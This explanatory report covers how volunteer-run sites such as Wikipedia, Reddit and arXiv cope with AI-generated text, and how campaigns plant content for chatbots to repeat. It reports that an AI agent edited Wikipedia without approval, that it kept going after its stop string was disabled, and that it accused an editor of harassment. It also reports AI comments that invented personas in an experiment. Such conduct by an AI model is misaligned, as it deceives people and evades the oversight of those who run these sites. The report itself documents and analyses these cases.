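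In 2023 editors had thought a ban too harsh, but opinion had since changed considerably. Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, said that cautious optimism was giving way to "genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). The editor Barkeep49 told Adair that the rule still recognised that language models have uses. David Lovett, another veteran, thought the rule was not strict enough.

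The guideline is hard to enforce for the same reason that machine-written text is hard to count. According to the guideline, some people naturally write like a chatbot, so editors need more evidence than style before they punish anyone. A reviewer who suspects AI therefore often still has to check the sources. The guideline helps when the evidence is clear, because the reviewer can remove the text without arguing over each claim.

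Software now discourages some machine-written text before it reaches a reviewer. Since September 2026 the editing page on English Wikipedia has warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot, and the other language editions adopted the warning in October. People can avoid the warning by retyping the text, but those in a hurry may not bother.

### TomWikiAssist

Two weeks before the March vote, volunteers caught an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) editing Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how an account of that name began writing about AI safety and forecasting in the first week of March and created several articles. Volunteers who check new pages recognised the style and raised the matter on 6 March. The agent replied that it ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act unattended.

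An editor posted a string of characters intended to trigger Claude's safety features and stop the agent, and the account stopped posting. An administrator blocked the account for running a bot without the approval that Wikipedia has long required. Some days later the administrator asked what the agent was for, and it answered on its talk page, naming its supposed operator. An editor tried the string again, but it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then accused that editor of harassment and asked others to file a complaint. Administrators removed its access to the talk page.

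In its blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), the agent TomWikiAssist called the block fair but objected to the questions about who ran it. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is a technology executive at a financial firm. According to Gizmodo, he said that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reports that he was also surprised "how upset some people got". Some editors suspected that a person was posing as an agent, though the block would have been justified in that case too.

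The agent did little damage and volunteers caught it within days, but its writing was easy to recognise and it admitted to being an agent when they asked. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections that hid its origin. They blocked it as well. Neither case shows how many agents edit unnoticed.

Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work 24 hours a day and disrupt far more pages than a person using a chatbot. The operator no longer needs to paste the text, which removes the last natural limit on how much of it arrives. Some editors argued that the old rules against bot-like editing were enough. Others replied that those rules were meant for programs that edit very fast, whereas an agent can make ten edits a day, like a keen newcomer.

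### WikiVault in Korea

Korean Wikipedia's volunteers took almost the opposite approach and built their own AI tool. One interviewed editor said the edition had about a tenth as many articles as the English one but only 2.5% as many active contributors. Many of its articles are translations, and ordinary translation programs break the codes that Wikipedia uses for links, footnotes and tables. A long-standing editor, with funding and testing from Wikimedia Korea, developed WikiVault, which uses a language model to translate an English article and then repairs the codes. An editor then checks the translation against the original, corrects it and publishes it.

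In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), Song, Yoo and colleagues studied the tool from its release on 1 May 2025 to 23 February 2026. They interviewed ten of its 55 users and analysed the edition's public records, where the software had automatically tagged WikiVault edits.

| Korean Wikipedia, nearly ten months | Total | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who edited | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
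| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added (megabytes) | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

Nearly 80% of these 55 people were experienced editors who had made more than 1,000 edits before they first used the tool. Almost all of the 55 used it to translate. Their review habits varied widely. One person compared the English article, WikiVault's version and a Google translation before publishing, while another published at once and added the article to a list to check later.

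Volunteer reviewers fell behind. An interviewee said that 3,366 articles remained on the public list where volunteers track unreviewed translations. That number equals 44% of the articles created with WikiVault, although the list may also include translations made in other ways. Editors formed a team to work through the backlog, and when it persisted they discussed slowing the tool down. On 23 February 2026 they introduced a daily limit for each user. The person who proposed it feared that without it someone would call for a complete ban on AI. The study's data end on the same day, so they cannot show whether the limit worked.

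The researchers paired 4,360 new WikiVault articles with others from the same week and subject area, also matching on whether an English version existed. WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer twelve weeks later. In their first week they were about 14 percentage points more likely to have some text removed, but after that other editors worked on them hardly more than on the matched articles. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the articles may have kept their extra length because the translations were good or because nobody looked at them closely.

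Translated articles brought English Wikipedia's editorial choices into Korean Wikipedia. One administrator said that an English article might call an athlete one of the world's best, which Korean editors would consider a breach of neutrality even with a source. Another editor found the English article on Malaysia well written but unlike the way Malaysians see their own country. Some users also began to treat English layouts and conventions as the correct ones. Several trusted the English footnotes without checking them, partly because the cited books were hard to find in Korea. An error in an English article, such as a wrong population figure, could then be repeated in the Korean one.

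WikiVault did not crowd out local subjects overall. The amount of text added to articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly steady, and editors organised events to write about Korean topics in response to concerns that local subjects would be neglected.

Song and colleagues name three conditions that helped the community learn from the experiment. WikiVault had legitimacy because community members built it for a task they cared about. It had limitations because users had to switch it on in their settings, a hurdle the developers intended. It was legible because the tags let everyone see how much text the tool was adding and how much of it nobody had reviewed.

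The claim to legitimacy is weaker than it sounds, because the developers expected an exhausting argument about AI and did not announce the tool to the wider community until people could try it. The interviews also included only people who had used the tool, one of whom later joined the research team. But the tags made the backlog visible, whereas English Wikipedia's editors usually can't see how much text needs review when people paste from a chatbot without disclosing it. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, paid translators using AI swapped sources and added unsupported sentences in several editions until editors restricted them.

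### Limits on each contributor

arXiv, the site where many scientists post papers before journals review them, tried a similar limit for a much larger crowd. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable but do not review them in full. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October arXiv let each submitter post only two papers a month, and called this a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education reported in November.

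A per-person cap works when a few people produce most of the excess. WikiVault's 55 users averaged 138 new articles each, so a daily limit could slow them considerably. arXiv's October total required at least 21,076 submitters at two papers each, and a cap doesn't affect people who would have posted only one or two anyway. Submissions might have risen faster without the cap, and one month is too short to judge. But when AI leads many people to write slightly more, a community has to find more reviewers, check less thoroughly or turn away some honest work.

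### From AI text to AI training

Machine-written text that volunteers miss can end up in the training data of later models. For example, a chatbot might invent the Tarnbeck mill, a hurried editor might paste the claim into the article, and an AI developer might copy the page for training. The next model would learn about the mill from a source that developers trust because people check it. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) warns that such articles will contaminate training data.

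With retrieval, AI systems can draw on machine-written text within days of its publication. *RAG Collapse* (2026) ran a detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited and classified 38.9% of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Allaham and Diakopoulos found 16%, but they used different questions and a different detector, so the true share is uncertain.

The best-known evidence of harm is an experiment that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next version on that output, and repeated the process. Each version lost some of the rarer patterns in the original text, a decline researchers call model collapse. By the ninth version, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

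The experiment replaced the human text with machine text at every step, which does not happen on the web. When the team kept 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that models did not collapse if each generation trained on all the earlier human text plus the new machine text. Developers also deliberately train on machine-written text, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3.

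Wikipedia probably contributes very little to any such collapse. The English edition has about seven million articles and gains fewer than 200,000 a year. If 5% of the new ones are machine-written, they add less than 0.15% to the total each year, not counting text added to older articles. False facts about little-covered subjects, such as the mill, are a more realistic danger. Nobody has yet traced enough errors from chatbots into Wikipedia and on into later models to show how often this happens.

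The risk is greatest in languages with little other text online. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia, had found that almost all its articles came from people who did not speak the language, many of them using machine translation. He asked Wikimedia to close the edition, and its language committee agreed. A translation program trained on those pages would have reproduced their mistakes, and contributors who used it would have added those mistakes to Wikipedia again.

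## Reddit's moderation and campaigns that plant text for chatbots

English Wikipedia's editors banned most machine-written article text in March 2026, but Reddit has no such site-wide rule. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, wrote that month that AI-assisted writing is "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". He left each subreddit to set its own standard, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). The company tries to ensure that a person runs each account, however that person writes. A marketing agency can get around this by paying real people to praise a product, and a chatbot may then repeat their comments as honest advice.

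### Who removes what

Suppose the consultant who tried to soften the flood paragraph in Tarnbeck's Wikipedia article moves on to Reddit, because he wants chatbots to recommend the builder's riverside houses. When someone on a retirement subreddit asks where to live, he replies with a warm story about his parents' new home in Tarnbeck.

Reddit's software first checks each account for suspicious signals from the moment it is opened, and can remove spam on any subreddit. Paid staff, whom users call admins, enforce sitewide rules, including bans on spam and vote rigging. They can remove a post, warn its author, or suspend or permanently ban the account, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), which the company filed with the state of California.

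The subreddit's moderators add their own checks. Most large subreddits use AutoModerator, a program that applies rules the moderators write, such as "hold any comment from an account less than 30 days old". The moderators review held comments by hand, in the same queue as posts that users have reported. A consultant who bought a five-year-old account would pass the age rule.

If the comment appears, upvotes can lift it towards the top of the thread, where a search engine is more likely to use it as a snippet. A few fake upvotes in the first hour can therefore help the consultant more than better writing.

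The volunteer who remembers the flood could restore the paragraph on Wikipedia, but she can't edit the consultant's comment on Reddit. She can only reply to it, vote it down or report it. If she reports it, a moderator has to decide whether a story about somebody's parents is advertising. If nobody does, the comment can stay up for years, because few people reread old threads the way Wikipedia's editors return to articles.

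Moderators also get their powers differently, because whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and chooses the others without an election. The consultant could start a subreddit about riverside retirement and decide which comments stay, subject only to Reddit's rules.

Reddit's volunteer moderators still made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments between July and December 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Many of those removals were unrelated to spam, because moderators also delete insults, repeated questions and off-topic posts.

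### The 2023 protest

Moderators relied partly on software that outsiders had built, and in 2023 Reddit made much of it too expensive to run. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), Reddit announced in April 2023 that, from 1 July, a registered program could make 100 API requests a minute for free and its developer would pay 24 cents per 1,000 requests beyond that.

Reddit's price was low for a small program but unaffordable for a popular app. Christian Selig, who wrote the Reddit app Apollo, said that his users made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. He closed the app.

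*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) explains that many moderators used third-party apps because these had tools that Reddit's official app lacked. Reddit promised that moderation bots would keep free access, and it exempted some apps for blind users. Moderators who worked on their phones still lost the apps they used.

Almost 7,000 subreddits, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science, went private on 12 June 2023 in protest over Reddit's prices, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which reports an experiment that was running on Reddit at the time. Making a subreddit private hides it from non-members, so the protest cut off readers, search engines and advertisers. Some subreddits stayed closed for weeks. Reddit kept its prices and replaced moderators of large subreddits who refused to reopen them.

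The volunteers behind BotDefense, a program that thousands of subreddits used to ban spam accounts, shut it down later that year. They blamed Reddit's treatment of moderators and outside developers. A policy meant to keep AI companies from taking Reddit's text for free thus led to the loss of one of the site's defences against automated text. The harm is hard to judge because Reddit was adding its own moderation tools in the same period.

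Stack Overflow's moderators, who went on strike that summer, were more successful than Reddit's. The company had told them to stop removing most posts they suspected were AI-generated, but after negotiations it agreed to let them remove such posts. Their demand cost Stack Overflow little money, whereas Reddit's moderators were asking Reddit to give up a source of income shortly before it sold shares to the public.

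### What Reddit counts

Reddit published five statistics on spam and fake accounts in 2026. Huffman gave the first three in two posts to users, and the company gave the other two in a blog post on 6 July. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) describes the later of Huffman's posts.

| What Reddit counted | Figure | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts removed | 100,000 a day on average | March 2026 |
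| Views of spam prevented | Up to 23 million a day | June 2026 |
| Fake votes cancelled | Nearly 2 million a day | June 2026 |
| Spam posts and comments caught | 25,000 a day in the first quarter | July 2026 |
| Users' exposure to spam | 20% lower than a year earlier | July 2026 |

The 23 million figure is a maximum, so the number on a typical day may be much lower. Reddit removes about four times as many accounts as spam posts, which makes sense if it catches most accounts before they post. Social Media Today took the figures as a sign of much more fake activity, but Reddit told reporters it was finding more spam mainly because its tools had improved.

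None of the five figures measures what Reddit missed. The number of spam posts it catches depends on two things:

spam caught = spam posted × share caught

Reddit's published figure of 25,000 pieces of spam caught a day doesn't show how much gets through. If Reddit catches 90% of spam, people post about 27,800 pieces a day and some 2,800 get through. If it catches half, people post 50,000 and 25,000 get through.

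The 20% fall concerns what users saw, but Reddit can count a view as exposure to spam only if it eventually recognises the post as spam. The story about the consultant's parents would count as an ordinary comment in both years. A better method is to draw a random sample of posts, have trained people investigate them closely, and estimate the share that is fake. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published estimates of this kind for some types of banned content. Even trained reviewers would miss some paid praise, but they could find the kinds of spam that the software overlooks.

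The figures also leave out honest posts that Reddit removed by mistake, which usually become more common as a filter gets stricter.

In 2025 Reddit began letting users hide their posting history, and moderators reported that bot farms were using the feature to avoid detection. Hiding the history makes it harder to notice, for example, that an account has recommended the same vitamin in nine subreddits. Reddit's own systems still have access to the hidden history, and moderators can see it for a limited time after the person posts in their subreddit, but ordinary readers, whose reports moderators depend on, can't see it.

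### Proving that a person is there

Under the March 2026 policy, Reddit may ask an account that shows signs of automation to prove that a human is behind it. Huffman said these checks would be rare. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Developers can register permitted bots, which then carry an "App" label.

The lightest check is a passkey, a login that requires someone to touch or unlock a device. This shows that a person was probably present, but one employee could approve thirty accounts on the same phone. Huffman prefers services such as World ID, which scans a person's eyes to confirm that they are unique without giving Reddit their name. Reddit would ask for government identity documents only where the law requires it, naming Britain and Australia.

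Some users said they would leave if Reddit made any identity check compulsory. Others feared that opponents would accuse them of being bots to silence them, since Reddit planned to use informal accusations in comments as one of its signals for detecting bots. Human posts can also look automated. Graham and Carlon (2026) found in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* that Reddit users post repetitive, bot-like messages by hand, with some automation, or entirely by program.

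These checks make it harder to run a thousand accounts, but they do much less to stop an agency with twenty employees who can each prove they are human.

### Answer-engine optimisation as a business

Answer-engine optimisation, which marketers also call generative engine optimisation, means writing or placing text so that AI systems will repeat it in their answers. It grew out of search engine optimisation, the practice of getting a client's website higher in Google's results. The buyers are mostly companies whose customers have started asking chatbots what to buy. Investors expect the trade to grow, and a funding round in February 2026 valued Profound, one of the firms selling these services, at more than $1 billion.

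Much of the work is harmless. An agency may rewrite a client's product page so that programs can easily find the price and dimensions, or measure how often ChatGPT mentions the client and its rivals. It becomes a problem when an agency poses as an ordinary customer. Shopifreaks' *Brands are spamming Reddit's r/biohackers* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media, describes agencies that use old accounts whose history looks human, or pay real people, to slip a brand name into busy threads.

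A popular forum is more useful for planting text than a new website. If the Tarnbeck builder sets up a site called Best Places to Retire, a search engine probably won't rank it highly, and an answer that cites it will look odd to a careful reader. A Reddit thread titled "Where should my parents retire?" may already rank well and closely match what people type, and strangers' upvotes and replies make the recommendation look independent. Google and OpenAI also pay for live access to Reddit's posts, so a new comment may reach their systems quickly. The consultant gets these advantages by posting one comment. In the Cornell Tech simulation, one short addition was often enough to get an invented product into a report.

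Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM sells this service, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day. Reddit had taken some of the same posts down. Her answer was to keep publishing at regular intervals, so that new posts replace the ones Reddit removes. The arithmetic favours her:

planted posts visible at any time = new posts per day × average days each one survives

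As a hypothetical example, if an agency adds one post every two days and each stays up for four days, two are visible on average. If moderators halve the time each post stays up, the agency can keep two visible by posting twice as often, which takes little extra work if a chatbot writes them. Moderators gain more by removing posts before a search engine records them, or by banning the accounts, because a believable old account is harder to replace than a post.

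Ahmed also said that some clients in specialised industries had gained citations by starting their own subreddits. A company that moderates the only forum on its product can remove complaints as well as write praise. According to the Star, she thinks the tactic has become riskier because Reddit now suspends more accounts.

The value of a planted post also depends on the AI developer. When ChatGPT's citations of Reddit collapsed in August 2026, the service an agency had sold to get clients into ChatGPT's answers through Reddit lost most of its value, while posts written for Google's systems lost much less.

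### r/Biohackers

The moderators of r/Biohackers decided that removing individual posts was no longer enough. Their subreddit covers supplements, experimental drugs and other attempts to improve the body or live longer. Peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and hormone replacement therapy had become very popular subjects there. Some peptides are approved medicines, such as the weight-loss drug semaglutide. Sellers offer others online without approval, often as chemicals "for research".

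In late May 2026 the moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). They moved the discussion into weekly megathreads, single threads where everyone comments, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). The moderators explained that "companies are using us for AEO". They also said that a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written text had put pressure on quality, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

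Moderators said they could identify planted posts only by patterns across many posts, because the posts had become so convincing. They worried about removing genuine users' posts by mistake, and about missing a post for a dubious product that then hurt someone. If they ban a whole subject, they don't have to decide whether each author is a patient or a salesman, because AutoModerator can hold any new post with certain words in the title.

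The ban should also make planting less profitable. A post titled "Which peptide healed your tendon?" has its own address and headline, which a search engine can match to a user's question. The same words are much harder to find as one of 300 comments in a weekly megathread. But a seller can still comment in the megathread, add to an old thread that is still open, or move to another subreddit with fewer moderators.

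The ban makes Reddit less useful to honest users. Someone whose doctor has just prescribed hormones for menopause can no longer ask a question in her own post and collect replies for a week. She has to comment in a shared thread, where her question competes with hundreds of others and gets less attention once the next thread opens. Other women with the same question will struggle to find the answers, and so will chatbots, which may rely on a seller's website instead. The ban covers hormone therapy, an established treatment, as well as substances that have hardly been tested in humans, although the moderators' complaint was about the sellers of both.

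A narrower rule that let only long-standing members start threads on these subjects would have shut out newly diagnosed patients, who often open an account to ask their first question, but not agencies with old accounts. The moderators were few and unpaid, and the sellers had money to spend, so the ban was reasonable. To find out whether it changed what chatbots recommend, someone would have to ask the same chatbots the same health questions before and after the ban, and also track a comparable subreddit that had no ban.

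### The University of Zurich's experiment

Commercial agencies rarely publish their methods. Researchers at the University of Zurich did something similar for science, and afterwards they explained how.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds, so the researchers could use deltas to measure persuasion. The subreddit forbids undisclosed AI-written comments, and the researchers did not ask permission from the moderators or the people they argued with.

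For each post the researchers chose, language models wrote several possible replies, another model picked the most persuasive, and a researcher looked at it before posting it. Some replies used only the text of the post. Others also used the poster's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had already earned deltas in the subreddit. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments.

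| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta, according to the draft paper |
|---|---|
| AI with a guessed profile of the poster | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | About 3% |

The profile made almost no difference, which is mildly reassuring about the risk of personalised manipulation. The gap between AI and humans is harder to interpret because the instructions, which Willison published, told the models not to lie about facts but allowed them to invent a persona and share details of past experiences. In one reply the AI posed as a trauma counsellor, and in another as a rape survivor. Willison (2025) pointed out that the result might show only that people who can invent personal stories win more arguments than people who stick to the truth about themselves. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of invention, the researchers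 would have needed AI replies without invented personal stories, or human debaters who were also allowed to invent them.

The research team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told their users on 26 April. The researchers argued that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be in a real setting, that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators answered that people came to the subreddit to argue with other people and had never agreed to be test subjects. They also cited a less intrusive design, in which OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts copied from the same subreddit and shown the replies to paid evaluators without posting them.

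The moderators had the better argument. The researchers' case for secrecy depends on how much they could learn from the experiment, and the invented personas greatly reduced that. The researchers also falsely told the model, in its instructions for guessing users' profiles, that the users had given informed consent.

According to the Washington Post (2025), the university confirmed that an ethics committee had reviewed the wider project the year before and that the Reddit work was one of its four studies. The committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and sent formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment deeply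 wrong, both morally and legally.

Lee also said that Reddit had detected many of the accounts. Others kept posting for months on a subreddit whose members are unusually practised at finding flaws in arguments. The team then disclosed its involvement, which an agency selling peptides would have no reason to do.

### The Pravda network

A pro-Russian campaign built its own websites, which answer-engine marketers consider the weaker route. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, described a coordinated group of more than 190 sites. Researchers now call it the Pravda network, after a word in many of the web addresses, though it has no connection with the Soviet newspaper. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, translated into dozens of languages.

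The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Hardly anyone reads them, yet they published about 3.6 million articles in a year. The group used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it.

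The text could reach a chatbot through its training data or through a search. Training is the less certain route because developers remove a large share of repeated text, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. However, translations of one article into twenty languages do not count as copies, and a planted claim needs few documents if nothing contradicts it. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)*, the report on a model for European languages, describes how its developers removed the network's sites before training because of this danger, along with other sites under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this.

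The campaign has also reached volunteer-run sites. The Atlantic Council study that the House Oversight Committee cited in its letter to the Wikimedia Foundation found almost 2,000 links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles in 44 languages. A claim from a website that few people trust looks much more credible when an encyclopedia cites it.

### What the audits of chatbots found

In March 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, published the audit that made the network famous. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the sites had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as an innocent question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.2%, and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western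 AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that this showed successful grooming. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its coding rules, and that it had used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters. They also objected that NewsGuard had mixed answers repeating a claim with answers flagging it as false, but this objection is weaker because the published figures separate the two.

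Their alternative explanation was the data void, a subject on which reliable sources have written little or nothing. No serious newspaper will have covered an invented biological laboratory in Armenia, for example, so a search for it may return only propaganda.

To test this, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five were closely based on claims so specific that nobody had debunked them.

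Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave almost all of those links. The links were concentrated in the obscure questions:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Claims too specific for anyone to have debunked | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

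If flooding the web had worked in general, the links should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore suggest funding good reporting on neglected subjects and putting warnings on searches that return little reliable material.

Their own numbers leave part of the question unanswered. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used the link to support a false claim, so 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim had no Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21. Its mistakes may have come from other websites, from training, or from a tendency to agree with the question, and a count of links cannot distinguish between these. The sample was also small, and 32 answers to one question are less informative than one answer to each of 32 questions.

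Of the 30 chatbot answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting the false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third described the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", which would leave a reader thinking that the laboratory might exist.

Data voids and deliberate seeding are compatible explanations. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that the two audits fit together because propaganda does best where nobody else has written anything. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes people exploiting such gaps by repeating a particular term across many fringe sites until searches for it return little else. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites translate everything, famous or obscure, whereas someone looking for gaps would be more selective. That is a fair point about the network's intentions, but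 it matters less to a developer, because a campaign that publishes 3.6 million articles will fill some gaps without aiming at them.

### Later audits

Audits since then have found few links to the Pravda network and many to better-known Russian outlets. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, put 300 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages, on five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine. Only two links in the answers went to the Pravda network, but 18% of the answers cited a source that the institute attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT.

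The wording of the question made a large difference, though the language it was asked in hardly mattered. Neutral questions produced such sources 11% of the time, questions with a pro-Russian slant 18%, and requests for material to support a fixed view 24%. One of these requests asked for examples of Ukraine grabbing men off the street to conscript them.

An answer about peace talks may need to link to a Russian ministry to report Moscow's position, so a citation of this kind isn't always a failure. The institute counted citations and did not check whether the answers were true, so its 18% can't be compared with NewsGuard's 33.5% or the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Still, at the 11% rate for neutral questions, a user who asks about the war several times has a good chance of seeing a state source, perhaps without a label.

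In a smaller check published in November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that a few questions turned up Ukrainian newspapers and no Pravda links, and that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims that NewsGuard had tested. The author called the test anecdotal.

In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had found Gemini and other chatbots citing such propaganda in answers about the war. In the October 2025 audit, Gemini had cited the fewest Russian state sources of the four chatbots and was the only one to refuse some of the slanted requests. Evidently, a chatbot's results on one set of questions don't reliably predict its results on the next, and developers change their products between audits.

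The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wants developers to share a list of state-run sources and either block or label them. That would be fairly easy for RT's own website, but it would have missed an RT article that ChatGPT cited from a copy on azerbaycan.com when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. A list of websites wouldn't help with Reddit comments, because propaganda and honest advice appear on the same site.

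## Whether the sites are critical infrastructure, and the duties they already have

Governments list the power plants, water supplies and networks they most need to protect. Some people want sites such as Wikipedia on those lists, because false text on these sites now also reaches the public through chatbots. Being listed would bring government attention and, in Europe, legal duties. Several other laws already regulate the sites.

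### The legal tests

A law that Congress passed in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The government sorts it into 16 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). For most owners, the label means voluntary cooperation, such as sharing information about threats and getting free security help from federal agencies. Since March 2025, the Trump administration has been handing much of this work to the states.

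Officials have found the phrase "so vital" hard to apply. When the Department of Homeland Security asked the states for candidates, its database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks. The department later judged candidates for a priority list against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and damage to national security. That list had 1,404 entries in May 2021. A Wikipedia outage could hardly meet any of the four thresholds.

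The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates this work, published a list of vital functions instead of assets (CISA, 2019). The *National Critical Functions Set* has 55 entries, including providing internet-based content and information, and educating and training people. A function belongs on the list if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. "Corruption" describes an encyclopedia full of planted errors much better than "incapacity or destruction" does. But a vital function can survive the failure of one website that serves it, so the list doesn't make Wikipedia critical.

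The European Union has a more detailed test. Its directive on critical entities gave each member state until 17 July 2026 to identify critical organisations in 11 sectors. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service, has its infrastructure in that country, and would cause significant disruption if an incident affected it. Governments judge the disruption by how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long-lasting the effects would be, the organisation's market share, the area affected, and whether people have alternatives.

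Wikipedia would do well on the number of users and the area it serves. But the directive also lists the types of organisation that can qualify in each sector. Under digital infrastructure it includes internet exchanges, cloud services, data centres and the networks that deliver web pages, among others, but not sites that publish information. Cloudflare could therefore qualify, but the websites it serves could not. Another obstacle is that Wikimedia's main data centres are in the United States. A member state that wanted to protect Wikipedia this way would need a national law that goes beyond the directive.

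### Infrastructure as a shared resource

Scholars use "infrastructure" more loosely. In *Infrastructure: The Social Value of Shared Resources* (2012), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann sets three conditions. Many people can use the resource at once without using it up, they want it mainly for what it lets them do, and they do a wide range of things with it, some of which benefit people who never pay. Roads and basic research both meet these conditions.

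Wikipedia easily meets these criteria. In one experiment, Neil Thompson, Brian Flanagan and colleagues prepared more than 150 articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions and put a randomly chosen half on Wikipedia. They reported in a 2022 paper that courts then cited the decisions with Wikipedia articles over 20% more often than the others. The judges or their assistants were evidently using the site to find relevant decisions.

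Reddit meets the conditions less fully. Its threads help people do many things. But Frischmann argues that infrastructure usually works best when everybody can use it on equal terms, and Reddit charges AI developers for access and plans to make most readers sign in.

Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), distinguish the facilities that store knowledge from the artefacts they hold and the ideas in those artefacts. For Wikipedia, these are respectively the servers, the articles and the facts in them. Critical infrastructure law deals mostly with facilities, which are the easiest part of Wikipedia to replace.

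### Outage, decline and corruption

Wikipedia's English edition shut down for 24 hours in January 2012 to protest against two US copyright bills, and Turkey blocked every edition from April 2017 to January 2020. Turkish students and journalists lost a great deal, but the country's economy and hospitals kept working. Anyone can also download and republish the whole encyclopedia. A long outage at Reddit would make more information unavailable, because the company offers no free bulk copy. When thousands of subreddits closed in June 2023, people lost useful advice for days or weeks, but the closures caused no public emergency.

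A slow decline would do more harm than a sudden outage, because a backup can't supply the updates that volunteers would have made. A perfect copy of today's Wikipedia won't contain a town's population in 2030. There was no particular day during Stack Overflow's decline when an official could have declared an emergency. The EU directive is built around incidents, meaning events that disrupt a service or could do so, and the US statute around incapacity and destruction. Neither gives a government much reason to act when volunteers gradually leave over ten years.

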